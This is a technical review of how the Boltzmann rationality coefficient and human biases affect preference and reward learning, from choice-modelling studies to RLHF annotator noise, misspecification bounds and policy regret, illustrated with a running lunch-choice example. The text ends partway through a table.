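Ribeiro, Gschwandtner and Revoredo-Giha (2025), in *Combining Stated and Revealed Preferences for Valuing Attributes*, tested whether British shoppers and survey respondents had the same tastes in chicken. They used survey answers from 505 households and supermarket records from 9,948 others, all from 2016. The test rejected equal tastes when both sources had to share one scale (p < 0.001), but not when the scales could differ (p = 0.233). A researcher who ignored the difference in noise would have concluded that people want different things in surveys and in shops.

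The second result is weaker evidence of identical tastes than it looks. Ribeiro and colleagues also calculated how much extra people would pay for organic chicken. This amount is the weight on the organic label divided by the weight on price, so a coefficient that multiplies both cancels out. Yet the combined estimate was 9% above the estimate from the survey alone and 139% above the one from sales alone, so the survey figure was more than twice the sales figure. Unequal noise can't explain that gap. People may exaggerate how much they would pay when surveyed, or the sales data may be too weak to isolate the value of the label, since attributes of real products often occur together.

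A wrong assumption about noise can also distort predictions of behaviour. *A Comparison of Elasticities* (Hensher and Louviere, 1998) combined survey answers and actual travel choices from commuters in six Australian cities. A standard model fitted to the survey alone, with equal noise for every way of travelling, predicted that a 10% rise in fuel costs would reduce lone driving by about 7.5%. A model fitted to both sources, with a separate noise level for each way of travelling in each source, predicted a 4.7% reduction for the survey choices. For actual trips, the standard model fitted to those trips alone predicted a 0.9% reduction, and the model fitted to both sources predicted 0.5%.

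Hensher and Louviere suggest that such overestimates may explain why forecasts often predict more switching between cars and public transport than actually occurs. But they had no independent measure of the true response, and their estimates of the separate noise levels were imprecise. The two models also used different data, though this matters less because a pooled model with more restricted noise levels still predicted a reduction of about 8%.

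In another case, a difference in noise hardly mattered. *Estimating Recreation Benefits through Joint Estimation* (Whitehead and Lew, 2016) studied 204 anglers in southeast Alaska, using each angler's usual fishing site and four hypothetical choices. Several models showed a difference in scale between the real and hypothetical choices, but the models that ignored it gave nearly the same willingness to pay for extra halibut and salmon as a model that allowed for it.

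This fits the arithmetic above, because both sources covered trip cost and expected catch, so neither attribute depended on a single source. The models that ignored the difference between sources were also quite flexible, since they let tastes or noise vary by angler. Whitehead and Lew also counted each angler's usual site four times to balance the data, which made the real choices look more consistent than they were.

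### Noise or different tastes?

Giving each source its own coefficient creates a new risk. At β = 0, every reward function predicts the same random answers, so a learner that assumes everyone has the same tastes can attribute the majority's preferences to someone who answers at random.

Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, demonstrate the problem with simulated data in which one group chose according to fixed preferences and the other chose at random. When the model let the groups differ in noise, a standard test could lead the researcher to conclude that they had the same preferences. Davis and colleagues also examined a survey of 318 people about ways to compensate for damage to marine wildlife, and separated out 68 respondents who appeared to answer at random. They agree that ignoring unequal noise distorts the estimated values, but they recommend reporting each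 group's preferences on its own scale so that readers can see where the evidence for a preference is weak.

Researchers disagree about how much of the variation between people is noise. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010) describes an argument that much of the apparent variation in taste is variation in scale, where all of a person's weights rise or fall together. The paper compares models with taste variation, scale variation, or both on ten datasets. Davis and colleagues mention a later objection by Hess and Rose that such models may be unable to separate the two.

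### Annotators and prompts

Developers of language models usually pool comparisons from many annotators and prompts and train a single reward model on them, with no coefficient in the loss. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, tested whether annotators are equally reliable. They took the PRISM dataset, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored answers from several language models, and converted the scores into 42,306 comparisons. They then fitted one reward function for everyone and a coefficient that depended on each annotator's background.

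Reliability differed between groups of annotators. The coefficient was 0.28 higher for those aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline age group. It was 0.20 higher for people who were somewhat familiar with language models than for their baseline group, and 0.08 lower for those who weren't sure whether they had ever used one directly than for theirs. Fluent English added only 0.009. The 95% confidence intervals for all these differences exclude zero. The scale is arbitrary because Liu and colleagues had to fix the effect of one characteristic at 1 to separate the coefficient from the reward.

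All annotators shared one reward function, so an annotator with unusual tastes would look unreliable. Comparisons between pairs of answers may not be enough to resolve this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that if annotators belong to hidden groups with different tastes, no finite set of pairwise comparisons can identify the distribution of tastes. The learner would need rankings of at least three answers.

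The harm to the reward model depends on whether annotators' reliability is linked to what they are judging. Liu and colleagues treat an annotator's background as independent of the prompts and answers. If so, careful and noisy annotators are spread evenly over the questions, and moderate differences between them matter little. For example, if half the annotators have a coefficient of 0.8 and half 1.2, a learner with β̂ = 1 infers true reward gaps of 0.2, 1 and 3 as 0.20, 0.99 and 2.85.

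Differences in reliability do more damage when they coincide with differences in what is being judged. Suppose annotators judge politeness with a coefficient of 1.2 and accuracy with a coefficient of 0.8, because rudeness is easier to spot than falsehood. If each comparison tests only one quality, a reward model fitted with a shared coefficient will overvalue politeness relative to accuracy by 50%. With coefficients of 5 and 1, it would overvalue politeness by a factor of five. Modeling the annotators' demographics wouldn't reveal this, since the same person can be reliable about one quality and unreliable about another.

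Annotators can also be more reliable on some prompts than on others. If they are careful about mathematics and careless about poetry, a reward model that is flexible enough can still rank the answers to each prompt correctly, just as the learner got Ana's favourites right on both rushed and calm days. In practice, though, a reward model uses the same parameters for all prompts. If it learns the value of brevity mainly from mathematics and of originality mainly from poetry, it will give brevity too much weight wherever the two conflict.

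Some annotators are careless only some of the time. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two models of an annotator's commitment. In one, each annotator has a coefficient between 0 (random answers) and 1 (answers that follow the ideal Bradley–Terry model). In the other, an annotator either makes a full effort or labels at random.

Random labels limit how large a reward gap the learner can infer. Suppose a fifth of all labels are random and the rest follow the Bradley–Terry model with a coefficient of 1. A learner that applies this coefficient to every label would infer gaps of 0.78, 1.83 and 2.14 when the true gaps are 1, 3 and 5. No inferred gap can exceed 2.2, because even the worst answer wins a tenth of its comparisons. A reward model trained on such labels would hardly distinguish a good answer from an outstanding one when comparing each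 with a bad answer.

Noise distorts the learned reward much less when it follows the same rule for all comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from a single Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the labels a flawless annotator would have given. The paper's predicted relationship between the amount of data and the result still held, though the fit was slightly looser. Its theory also implies that more comparisons are needed for this relationship to hold when labels are noisy.

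Developers can respond to uneven data by giving some comparisons more weight in training. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) recommends this for reward models and demonstrates benefits on human preference data. It describes reward models' training data as noisy and often based on language models' judgements. Weighting can help when several sources answer the same questions, because it moves the average towards the better source. It can't correct the weights in Ana's case, because counting each of her hurried answers about speed as a fifth of an answer is a form of tempering and leaves the best-fitting weights at 5 and 1.

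### Which question to ask next

Some learning algorithms select their own queries, using β̂ both to predict how informative each possible query would be and to interpret the answer. A wrong β̂ can therefore lead to poorly chosen queries as well as misinterpreted answers.

Ghosal and colleagues calculated how informative demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands are in their gridworlds when the person has the same coefficient for all three. Demonstrations were the most informative when the person was careful, but comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when the person was noisy. The second result surprised them because a demonstration is a choice among all possible routes, so it might be expected to reveal more than a choice between two.

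A simplified version of their explanation, with invented numbers, shows why the order changes. Suppose Ana cares about only one quality of her lunch, either its spiciness or its size, and wants either as much or as little of it as possible. This makes four equally likely possibilities. The canteen has 20 dishes: one very spicy, one very mild, one very large, one very small and 16 ordinary ones. The dish that suits her is worth 1, its opposite is worth −1, and the rest are worth 0. The learner can let her pick from the whole menu, which resembles a demonstration, or ask her to choose between the very spicy and the very mild dish. It needs two bits of information to identify her taste, and on average it gets:

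| Ana's coefficient | Bits from the whole menu | Bits from the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 0.50 |

When Ana is noisy and can choose any dish, she usually picks an ordinary one, which reveals nothing about her taste. The comparison excludes ordinary dishes, but it covers only spiciness, so it is useless if she cares about size. It also provides at most half a bit of information on average. When she is careful, her choice from the whole menu reveals her taste almost completely.

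Suppose Ana's coefficient is 0.5 but the learner assumes 5. It lets her pick from the whole menu because it calculates an expected gain of 1.7 bits. Even with the correct coefficient, it would gain only about 0.02 bits from her choice, less than a quarter of what the comparison would have provided.

Ghosal and colleagues tested how much the correct coefficients matter for choosing questions and for interpreting answers when the feedback types differ in reliability. They compared four learners, one for each combination of correct or default coefficients in the two tasks. In the main test, the true coefficients were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stop commands, and the default was 1. The correct coefficients were particularly important for choosing questions, because a learner that knows them can ask for comparisons and avoid the nearly random demonstrations. If it then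 interprets a comparison with a coefficient of 1 instead of 10, it underestimates the coefficient, which does little harm.

An appendix reports the opposite result. The true coefficients were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stop commands, while the default was 10. The learner with the default mostly asked for demonstrations anyway, so using the wrong coefficients to choose questions did little harm. But it treated the answers as far more reliable than they were, and the coefficient used to interpret them had a large effect. In another test, the default was again too high for every type of feedback, but comparisons were the most reliable, and the coefficient mattered both for choosing questions and for interpreting answers.

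These results rule out any fixed procedure, such as starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons. They don't show how much of the harm came from sharing a coefficient, because the default of 10 was also too high for every feedback type, which is harmful on the gridworlds' fixed scale even without sharing. Separating the two errors would require adding a learner that uses the best single coefficient for all the feedback.

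### The user study

Ghosal and colleagues also tried their method on seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each participant saw five reward functions, which gave the value of each tile colour, and provided five demonstrations and five comparisons for each function. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult. The game ran at six steps per second, and anyone who failed to press a key in time kept moving in the same direction. For the comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps of each route were on each colour.

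The researchers fitted the coefficients to a participant's answers for four of the reward functions, then tried to infer the fifth. Repeating this for every reward function gave five trials per person, or 35 in all. They compared the results with those from a default coefficient of 1:

| Feedback used | Result of fitting the coefficients | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | better than the default | 0.02 |
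| Comparisons | no significant difference | 0.34 |
| Both, chosen by the learner | much better than the default | 0.0001 |

Participants answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so the default coefficient was too low for them and did little damage. The benefit was largest when the learner could choose between the two types, as the simulations would suggest.

The p-values overstate the evidence because the tests treat the 35 trials as independent. Each person contributed five trials, and any two of those five share most of the answers used to fit the coefficients. With only seven people, one or two unusual participants could strongly influence the results. The interface was also deliberately designed to make one type of feedback much harder to give, so the study shows only that a shared default can be harmful in that situation. Finally, participants pursued assigned rewards, so the study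 didn't test how reliably people express their own preferences.

### One person, several coefficients

Reliability can differ even within a single demonstration. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider someone who teaches a robot arm to carry a knife through a kitchen. The person carefully avoids the hot stove but pays less attention to keeping the knife away from people. Merker and colleagues simulate this with a separate coefficient β for each feature, so the demonstrations depend on the products β₁w₁, β₂w₂ and so on, where w is the feature's true weight. A feature the teacher neglects then looks the same as one the teacher doesn't care about, and the robot could conclude that the knife's distance from people hardly matters.

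If the learner's beliefs after the demonstrations are wrong about the neglected features, it has to use its first questions to correct them. Merker and colleagues compared this usual approach with a learner that kept its beliefs about the well-taught features, discarded those about the neglected ones, and assumed that irrelevant features had weights near zero. In simulated tasks that began with ten demonstrations, this learner did up to 30.8% better when it could ask only a few questions. Some of that gain may come from recognising the irrelevant features, which the usual approach doesn't attempt.

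## Does the coefficient matter when people err systematically?

Most of Ana's mistakes so far have been accidents, but people also make mistakes that go in the same direction every time. For example, they overvalue immediate rewards or expect things to turn out better than they do.

If the reward's scale is not fixed, a wrong rationality coefficient only rescales the inferred reward. But according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if an expert is slightly mistaken about the goal of the task, the inferred reward stays wrong no matter how many demonstrations the learner gets.

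### Mistakes that no coefficient can produce

Suppose Ana can eat noodles now, which are worth 2 to her, or walk to a stall and eat curry worth 3 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the curry is worth 2.7 now, so it is the better choice by 0.7. But Ana is short-sighted and chooses as if the discount factor were 0.5, which makes the curry seem worth only 1.5. With β = 1, she takes the noodles 62% of the time.

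No coefficient can produce this behavior from her true reward, just as none can produce a habit of taking whatever the board lists first. A learner that can fit rewards of any scale and assumes she discounts correctly estimates that the noodles are better by 0.5/β̂. This estimate is 2.5 if β̂ = 0.2 and 0.1 if β̂ = 5, and both values have the wrong sign.

With a fixed scale, a low β̂ at least delays the wrong conclusion. Suppose the learner again has two equally likely candidates, this time that noodles are better by 1 or that curry is better by 1. Ana prefers curry but mistakenly takes the noodles every day. As before, the learner is 99% sure after five lunches if β̂ = 1 and after 23 if β̂ = 0.2, but now it is sure of the wrong answer. The Boltzmann rule treats each lunch as an independent draw, so 23 repetitions of one mistake count as 23 pieces of evidence.

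A lower coefficient can describe a short-sighted person exactly, though, when the rewards are equally distant. If both stalls are one step away, the true difference in value is 0.9 times the reward gap, and Ana perceives 0.5 times the gap. She therefore behaves like a far-sighted person with β = 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If both stalls are two steps away, β is about 0.31. When one reward comes sooner, short-sightedness looks like a different preference rather than noise.

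Optimism is harder to account for by adjusting the coefficient. Suppose the curry stall is open only half the time, so a curry worth 3 averages 1.5, less than the noodles. An optimist overestimates the chance of a good outcome. If she multiplies the probability of each outcome by e raised to its value, and rescales, she believes the stall is open 95% of the time and heads there on 70% of days. The best-fitting coefficient is 0, because she usually makes the worse choice. If the curry is worth 6, walking to the stall is better by 1, and she does so 98% of the time, so the best-fitting coefficient is about 4. A learner that fitted β̂ in the second case and used it in the first would trust her choices far too much.

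There is also a more basic reason to doubt that the rule describes people with limited time and attention. The rule adds noise only to the final choice, so, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out, a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the value of every option exactly.

### What happens when a learner mistakes bias for noise

Chan and colleagues measured the damage in simulations. They began with the Bellman equation, which a flawless planner solves, and changed one part of it at a time:

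| Bias | Change to the planner |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | takes an average over actions that favours the better ones, instead of the best action |
| Illusion of control | raises the probability of each outcome to a power n, so a high n makes the likeliest outcome seem certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | raises or lowers the probability of outcomes with a high value |
| Prospect bias | shrinks large gains and losses, and can weigh losses more heavily |
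| Extremal bias | gives weight to the highest reward along the way instead of the total |
| Short-sightedness | uses a lower discount factor, or plans only a few steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | discounts the near future steeply and the far future less |

They ran these planners in 20 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. The learner saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and computed an exact posterior over the 64 candidate rewards. They scored each posterior by its log loss on the true reward. A learner that ignored the behaviour and gave all 64 candidates equal probability would score ln 64, or about 4.16.

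When the learner modeled the bias and its strength correctly, the bias often helped. With enough data, every type except prospect bias had at least one setting at which the learner did better than with a flawless planner. This is because biased people with different rewards may behave differently where flawless people would all do the same thing. In a driving simulator with four possible rewards, cars that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, and the learner's log loss was 1.38, almost exactly the score for random guessing (ln 4). Cars that planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if their reward put enough weight on speed. A learner that correctly modeled this short horizon had a log loss of 0.69.

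A learner that assumed people choose Boltzmann-rationally with β = 10 did much worse than one with the correct model, and could do worse than if it had kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a second reward is beyond their planning horizon. The Boltzmann learner assumes the person considered both, so it infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

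Whether a learner does better than its prior depends on the coefficient as well as the rule. At β̂ = 0 the learner keeps its prior exactly, so some coefficient always does at least as well as the prior. The experiment used β̂ = 10, which is far from 0. The discount factor was 0.99, so differences in value could build up over many steps, and the simulated people who really had β = 10 were among the most informative. The experiment shows that trusting a biased person too much can be worse than learning nothing from them, but it doesn't show that this happens at every β̂.

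Chan and colleagues also tested a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong parameter. In many cases it still did much better than the Boltzmann learner. Even a learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, did better than one that assumed noise.

The Boltzmann rule is one of the types in the table, so when a person follows it, a learner with a wrong β̂ has the right type but the wrong parameter. Having the right type doesn't guarantee a good result, since a learner that greatly overestimated β did worse after seeing three of Ana's lunches than if it had ignored them. The right type helps when the parameter is roughly right, or when the error makes the learner too cautious.

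### Fitting the coefficient to a biased person

Ghosal and colleagues asked whether a well-chosen β̂ could compensate for bias. In the same coloured gridworlds, they simulated people who were short-sighted, extremal or optimistic. Each person followed the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 but applied it to mistaken values. They again compared a default learner, a fitted learner and a third learner, which this time was given the exact bias.

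For demonstrations, the fitted coefficient reduced regret when people were short-sighted or extremal. It made little difference when they were optimistic, and regret rose as the optimism or pessimism became stronger. The default learner used the coefficient that generated the noise in people's choices, yet the fitted learner often did better. When the behavioural model is wrong in other ways, the most useful β̂ may differ from the person's own coefficient, because it also has to account for the mistakes that the model leaves out.

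The fitted learner often remained far behind the one that knew the bias. The gap was small in a test that combined short-sightedness with extremal bias:

| Learner | Regret |
|---|---|
| Default, β̂ = 1 | 0.37 ± 0.12 |
| Fitted β̂ | 0.11 ± 0.08 |
| Correct model of both biases | 0.05 ± 0.10 |

If the ranges are standard errors, as elsewhere in the paper, the test can't distinguish the fitted learner from the one with the correct model. The fitted learner's advantage over the default is large but uncertain, at roughly 1.8 standard errors if the two results are independent.

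The benefit of fitting β̂ also depended on the type of feedback. When short-sighted people compared two routes, fitting β̂ helped substantially at discount factors where the correct model could recover the reward. When they pressed a stop button, the improvement was slight and not significant. Ghosal and colleagues also note that a false belief about where moves lead will distort a demonstration, but should not affect a comparison between two finished routes. A learner that detected such a bias could ask for comparisons instead.

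To find out why fitting worked for one bias and failed for another, they examined what would happen with unlimited data. They first fitted β̂ separately for each possible reward function. For short-sighted people the fitted values were nearly the same, so a coefficient learned under one reward also suited the others. For optimists the values varied more, as in the example of the curry stall. They then measured how closely a Boltzmann chooser with any reward could imitate the biased person. Some reward always produced a close match to short-sighted behaviour, but none produced a close match to extreme optimism.

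Passing both tests wasn't enough when the discount factor was 0.1. The fitted coefficient was stable and the Boltzmann rule could imitate the behaviour well, but the fitted learner did worse than the one with the correct model. Almost every reward function imitated the person about equally well, so the learner couldn't identify the right one from the behaviour. If Ana hardly considered anything beyond her next step and both stalls were far away, she would turn left or right almost at random, whichever dish she preferred. Extreme optimism led to the same problem, except that all the reward functions imitated the person about equally badly. A fitted β̂ therefore limits the damage only if the true reward still explains the biased behaviour better than other reward functions do.

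### Learning the bias instead

If no coefficient suits a biased person, one might try to learn the bias along with the reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, but a learner that assumes only noise can't distinguish this from a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

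Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. If the learner attributes the missed deadline to a weakness for immediate rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys working through the night. An assistant that acted on this might create more overnight work for the student. The encouraging result about wrong parameters therefore helps only a designer who already knows roughly which bias people have.

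A learner cannot infer both the bias and the reward without further assumptions, because any reward function is consistent with a person who ignores it and happens to behave as observed. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two assumptions. In one version the learner first saw tasks with known rewards, and in the other it assumed that people plan nearly optimally. They trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning. This sometimes gave better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned so inaccurately that the losses far outweighed the gains.

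*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns the link between behaviour and reward from data, without assuming that the behaviour is nearly optimal. But supervised learning needs examples whose reward is already known, which Ghosal and colleagues also use to fit β̂. With only a few such examples, β̂ is much easier to estimate than a model of how someone plans, because it is a single number.

### A bound on the damage from a wrong model

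Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of a person guarantees a nearly correct reward. They measured the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real choice probabilities, which is zero when the two agree. They measured the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

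Their first theorem shows that if actions can vary continuously, then for any dataset and any assumed model, some person differs from the model by as little as we like, yet the learner gets that person's reward badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest possible. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the person's true reward favours numbers near 0. The person follows the Boltzmann rule, except that they greatly overrate a tiny interval next to 1. If the data consist of a single action in that interval, the learner infers a reward that favours numbers near 1.

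The construction puts the person's error exactly where the data lie. Such data are likely in the theorem's sense because the probability density is highest there, but the interval is so narrow that the person would rarely choose anything in it. Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

Their second theorem is more hopeful. Suppose the log-probability of a choice, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. This property is called strong log-concavity. The bound is then

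expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × divergence,

where the divergence is an average over the situations that the person visits, evaluated at the true reward.

With plenty of data, a short argument gives the same bound. The learner chooses the parameters with the lowest average log loss under its model. The true parameters' loss can be higher by at most the divergence. Because the loss curve bends by at least c, parameters at a distance d from the learner's choice have a loss at least (c/2) × d² higher. So for the true parameters, (c/2) × d² can't exceed the divergence. The published proof mistakenly treats an average over choices made under the true reward as if the person had made them under the inferred reward. The short argument avoids that step and needs log-concavity only in the assumed model.

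### What the bound implies for a wrong coefficient

Suppose noodles are better by 1, β* = 1, and the learner may infer any gap between −5 and 5. With unlimited data the results are:

| Assumed coefficient β̂ | Inferred gap | Squared error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 16 | 18 |
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.64 | more than 4 billion |

All three learners rank the dishes correctly. The squared errors of 16 and 0.64 come entirely from harmless rescaling, so a guarantee that keeps this error small is stricter than it needs to be. The bound is nearly exact for β̂ = 0.2 but useless for β̂ = 5, since no permitted gap has a squared error above 36. At β̂ = 5, a gap near 5 makes the choice practically certain, so the likelihood is almost flat there and c is almost zero.

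The assumption also fails for most rewards with many parameters. Hong and colleagues require the curvature in every situation and in every direction. But if two dishes differ only in taste, changing the weight on speed doesn't affect the choice, so the log-probability is flat in that direction. A choice among n options can provide curvature in at most n − 1 directions, so the assumption can hold for at most one parameter with two options and at most four with five possible moves.

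A weaker assumption would be enough, because the short argument requires curvature only in the average over situations. If some of Ana's choices involve taste and others involve speed, the average can curve in both directions. The constant c will still be tiny if the person rarely faces choices about some attribute.

The bound also doesn't cover weights of length one, for which a wrong coefficient can change the ranking. The argument works if the permitted rewards form a convex set, which contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. A range of gaps is convex, and so is the set of positive weights that add up to one. The set of vectors of length one is not convex, because the point halfway between two of them has length less than one. This lack of convexity allowed the likelihood of Ana's weights to have two peaks at β̂ = 5.

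For specific biases, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence itself. If the assumed discount factor is γ̂ and the person's is γ*, the divergence is at most

2 × number of actions × largest reward × |γ̂ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ*)).

With five actions, rewards up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this limit is 500. The model already predicts choices poorly at a divergence of 1, so the formula is not reassuring at such values.

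### Testing the bound

The experiments are more encouraging than the formulas. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time, and lava could trap the person. The learner knew everything except the goal's value, which it chose from 64 values between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated how often moves went astray, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, small differences between the person and the model led to small errors in the inferred value.

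Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft or had not finished learning the game. The error in the reward again grew gradually with the divergence.

For the last test, ten people played the game, and the researchers trained a single policy to imitate all of them. People tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The learner's model was a mixture of a near-optimal player and this imitation policy. The inferred position became more accurate as the imitation policy's share of the mixture grew.

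This is some evidence that human mistakes are not as adversarial as the first theorem allows. But every model in the last test lay on a direct path to the correct one, so the test doesn't show that improving a model in some respects while leaving it wrong in others will lead to a better reward. Each experiment also involved inferring only one number, which is the case where strong log-concavity is easiest to satisfy.

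Skalse and Abate raise three objections to the theory. Squared distance doesn't show whether two rewards rank policies the same way. The theory assumes one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. Hong and colleagues also leave strong log-concavity largely unexamined. The table of gaps above supports the first objection, and the argument about the number of options supports the third.

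Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and defend the choice of distance by noting that the learner may not know where its reward will be used, and that some environments turn a tiny error in reward into a large loss. In their gridworlds the waypoint has a known value of 1, which fixes the scale, so rescaling doesn't distort the squared distance. Their assumption of strong log-concavity also explains why a nearly correct discount factor is good enough in their theory, though Skalse and Abate prove that a nearly correct discount factor guarantees nothing in general. Potential shaping changes the reward without changing behaviour, so it creates a flat direction in the likelihood, which strong log-concavity rules out. Whether a designer can rely on the optimistic result depends on how much they already know about the form of the reward.

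### Do real mistakes look like noise?

Some people do err systematically. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined feedback that 50 people gave in real time to programs playing three simple games. Nearly identical stretches of play received very different scores at different moments. A low coefficient in the Boltzmann rule would produce roughly this inconsistency. But a person who reacts late, or who judges each moment against the one before, would also give inconsistent scores, and those errors would be systematic.

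Other mistakes clearly have a direction. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots, with the total reward of each clip displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the other robot looked clumsy or took an indirect path. Independent errors would rarely produce such agreement across many comparisons, since under the Boltzmann rule each person is more likely to choose the higher total. These choices may not be mistakes. If people value graceful movement, the designers' reward is incomplete, and changing β̂ cannot add what is missing.

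Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, changed people's preferences by changing what they believed about a self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, and another watched it drift across lanes and crash. Participants then compared clips of faster driving with clips of safer driving. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crash favoured the safer clips more often (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. The analysis included only answers given with extreme confidence.

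Even so, the result suggests that people's beliefs about how the world works do affect how they compare finished routes. People seem to consider what the car might do next, as well as what it did in the clip. Changing β̂ can make a learner more or less certain that people prefer the safer clip, but it can't explain why the two groups answer differently about the same clips.

Limited attention can also resemble a preference. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates drivers who consider only some of the objects on the road when they plan. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses the first patch but avoids the second, which lies near parked cars. One with a strong tendency crosses both. A learner that assumes full attention could easily conclude that the second driver doesn't mind hitting parked cars.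 Its method could estimate such tendencies from 125 simulated drives per driver, but the most dangerous tendencies were the hardest to identify, because drivers have good reason to pay attention where mistakes would do serious harm.

Researchers are also replacing the quantity in the choice rule. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites evidence that people's comparisons fit models based on regret, or on the change in expected reward, better than a model that adds up the reward within each clip. Its own method influences people so that their answers match the model the learner assumes. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) considers when people step in to correct a robot. One hypothesis is that the robot's behaviour seems steadily worse to them until they intervene, and another is that it seems to reach a peak and then decline.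 Either pattern would make the timing of a correction informative in a way that random error is not.

### Letting the coefficient vary with the mistake

A coefficient can counteract a systematic error if it is lower for mistaken choices than for the others. Horter and colleagues, who lower β for suspect choices, tested their method on two sets of questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, using simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. With the same positive β for every comparison, a reward model that fits these labels scores the biased answer (ln 3)/β higher than the correct one, so no fixed value corrects the ranking.

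Now suppose the biased labels have a coefficient of β₁ and the correct ones β₂. When the model's gap between the two answers is zero, each label pushes the gap in its own direction with a strength proportional to its coefficient. The correct answer comes out ahead if

3 × β₁ < β₂.

The program that detects bias must therefore give the biased labels less than a third of the coefficient it gives the correct ones. If biased labels were five times as common as correct ones, the limit would be a fifth.

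Horter and colleagues report that the method made the trained language model choose unbiased answers more often, even when most of the labels were biased. The improvement depends on information from outside the labels. The researchers corrected the language model's judgements of bias using 20 labelled examples of each type, and tuned the formula for β on questions with known answers, which don't exist for real preferences such as which of two poems is better.

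A low coefficient can also mean that the learner's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a program models Ana's choices using only taste and speed, but she always chooses the cheapest dish. If price is unrelated to taste and speed, her choices will look random under any weights the program tries, and the best-fitting β̂ will be close to zero. In *Learning Under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues treat low apparent rationality as a sign that the robot's possible objectives don't include the right one. Their robot estimates how rational the person's input appears and learns less from input that appears less rational. The same method would keep Ana's program from drawing false conclusions about taste and speed, but someone would still have to add price to its model.

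## How much does the resulting policy lose?

The safest way to use a learned reward is to pick the option with the highest score, because this depends only on the ranking. If a wrong coefficient stretches or shrinks every reward gap by the same factor, the program still picks the same option, and the regret is zero. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a language model writes N answers and the program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

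Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, calls the loss from picking the top-scored answer "temperature-zero regret." If the reward model can represent the truth and the best answer always wins by some minimum margin, this regret shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. For policies that keep some randomness, earlier work guarantees only that regret shrinks in proportion to one over that number. A reward model can therefore identify the best answer with far fewer comparisons than it needs to get the size of its scores right.

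If the scale is fixed and a wrong coefficient has changed the direction of the weights, the loss depends on which dishes are available. Suppose the canteen offers every mix of taste and speed on a circle of radius one around an average dish. The best dish is worth 1 to Ana and the average dish 0. A learner that puts her weights at 7.7° instead of 30° picks a dish worth 0.925. It loses only 7.5% because dishes close to the best one are nearly as good. If the menu has only two dishes, one with an extra point of taste and the other with three extra points of speed, the same learner always picks the tastier dish, although the faster one is worth 0.63 more to Ana.

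### Bets on an uncertain preference

Confidence matters when a wrong choice loses more than a right one gains. The learner in the earlier example assumes that either noodles or soup is better by 1, and has seen Ana eat noodles twice and soup once.

The canteen sells a prepaid noodle card. Ana gains 1 from it if she prefers noodles and loses 9 if she prefers soup, so the program should buy it only if the probability that she prefers noodles is above 90%. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives the general rule, which is to act when the probability that acting is right exceeds the loss from wrongly acting divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from wrongly holding back. For a second card, from which Ana would gain 1 or lose 1.5, the threshold is 60%.

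| Assumed coefficient β̂ | Probability that noodles are better | Card that costs 9 if wrong | Card that costs 1.5 if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | declines | declines, forgoes 0.33 |
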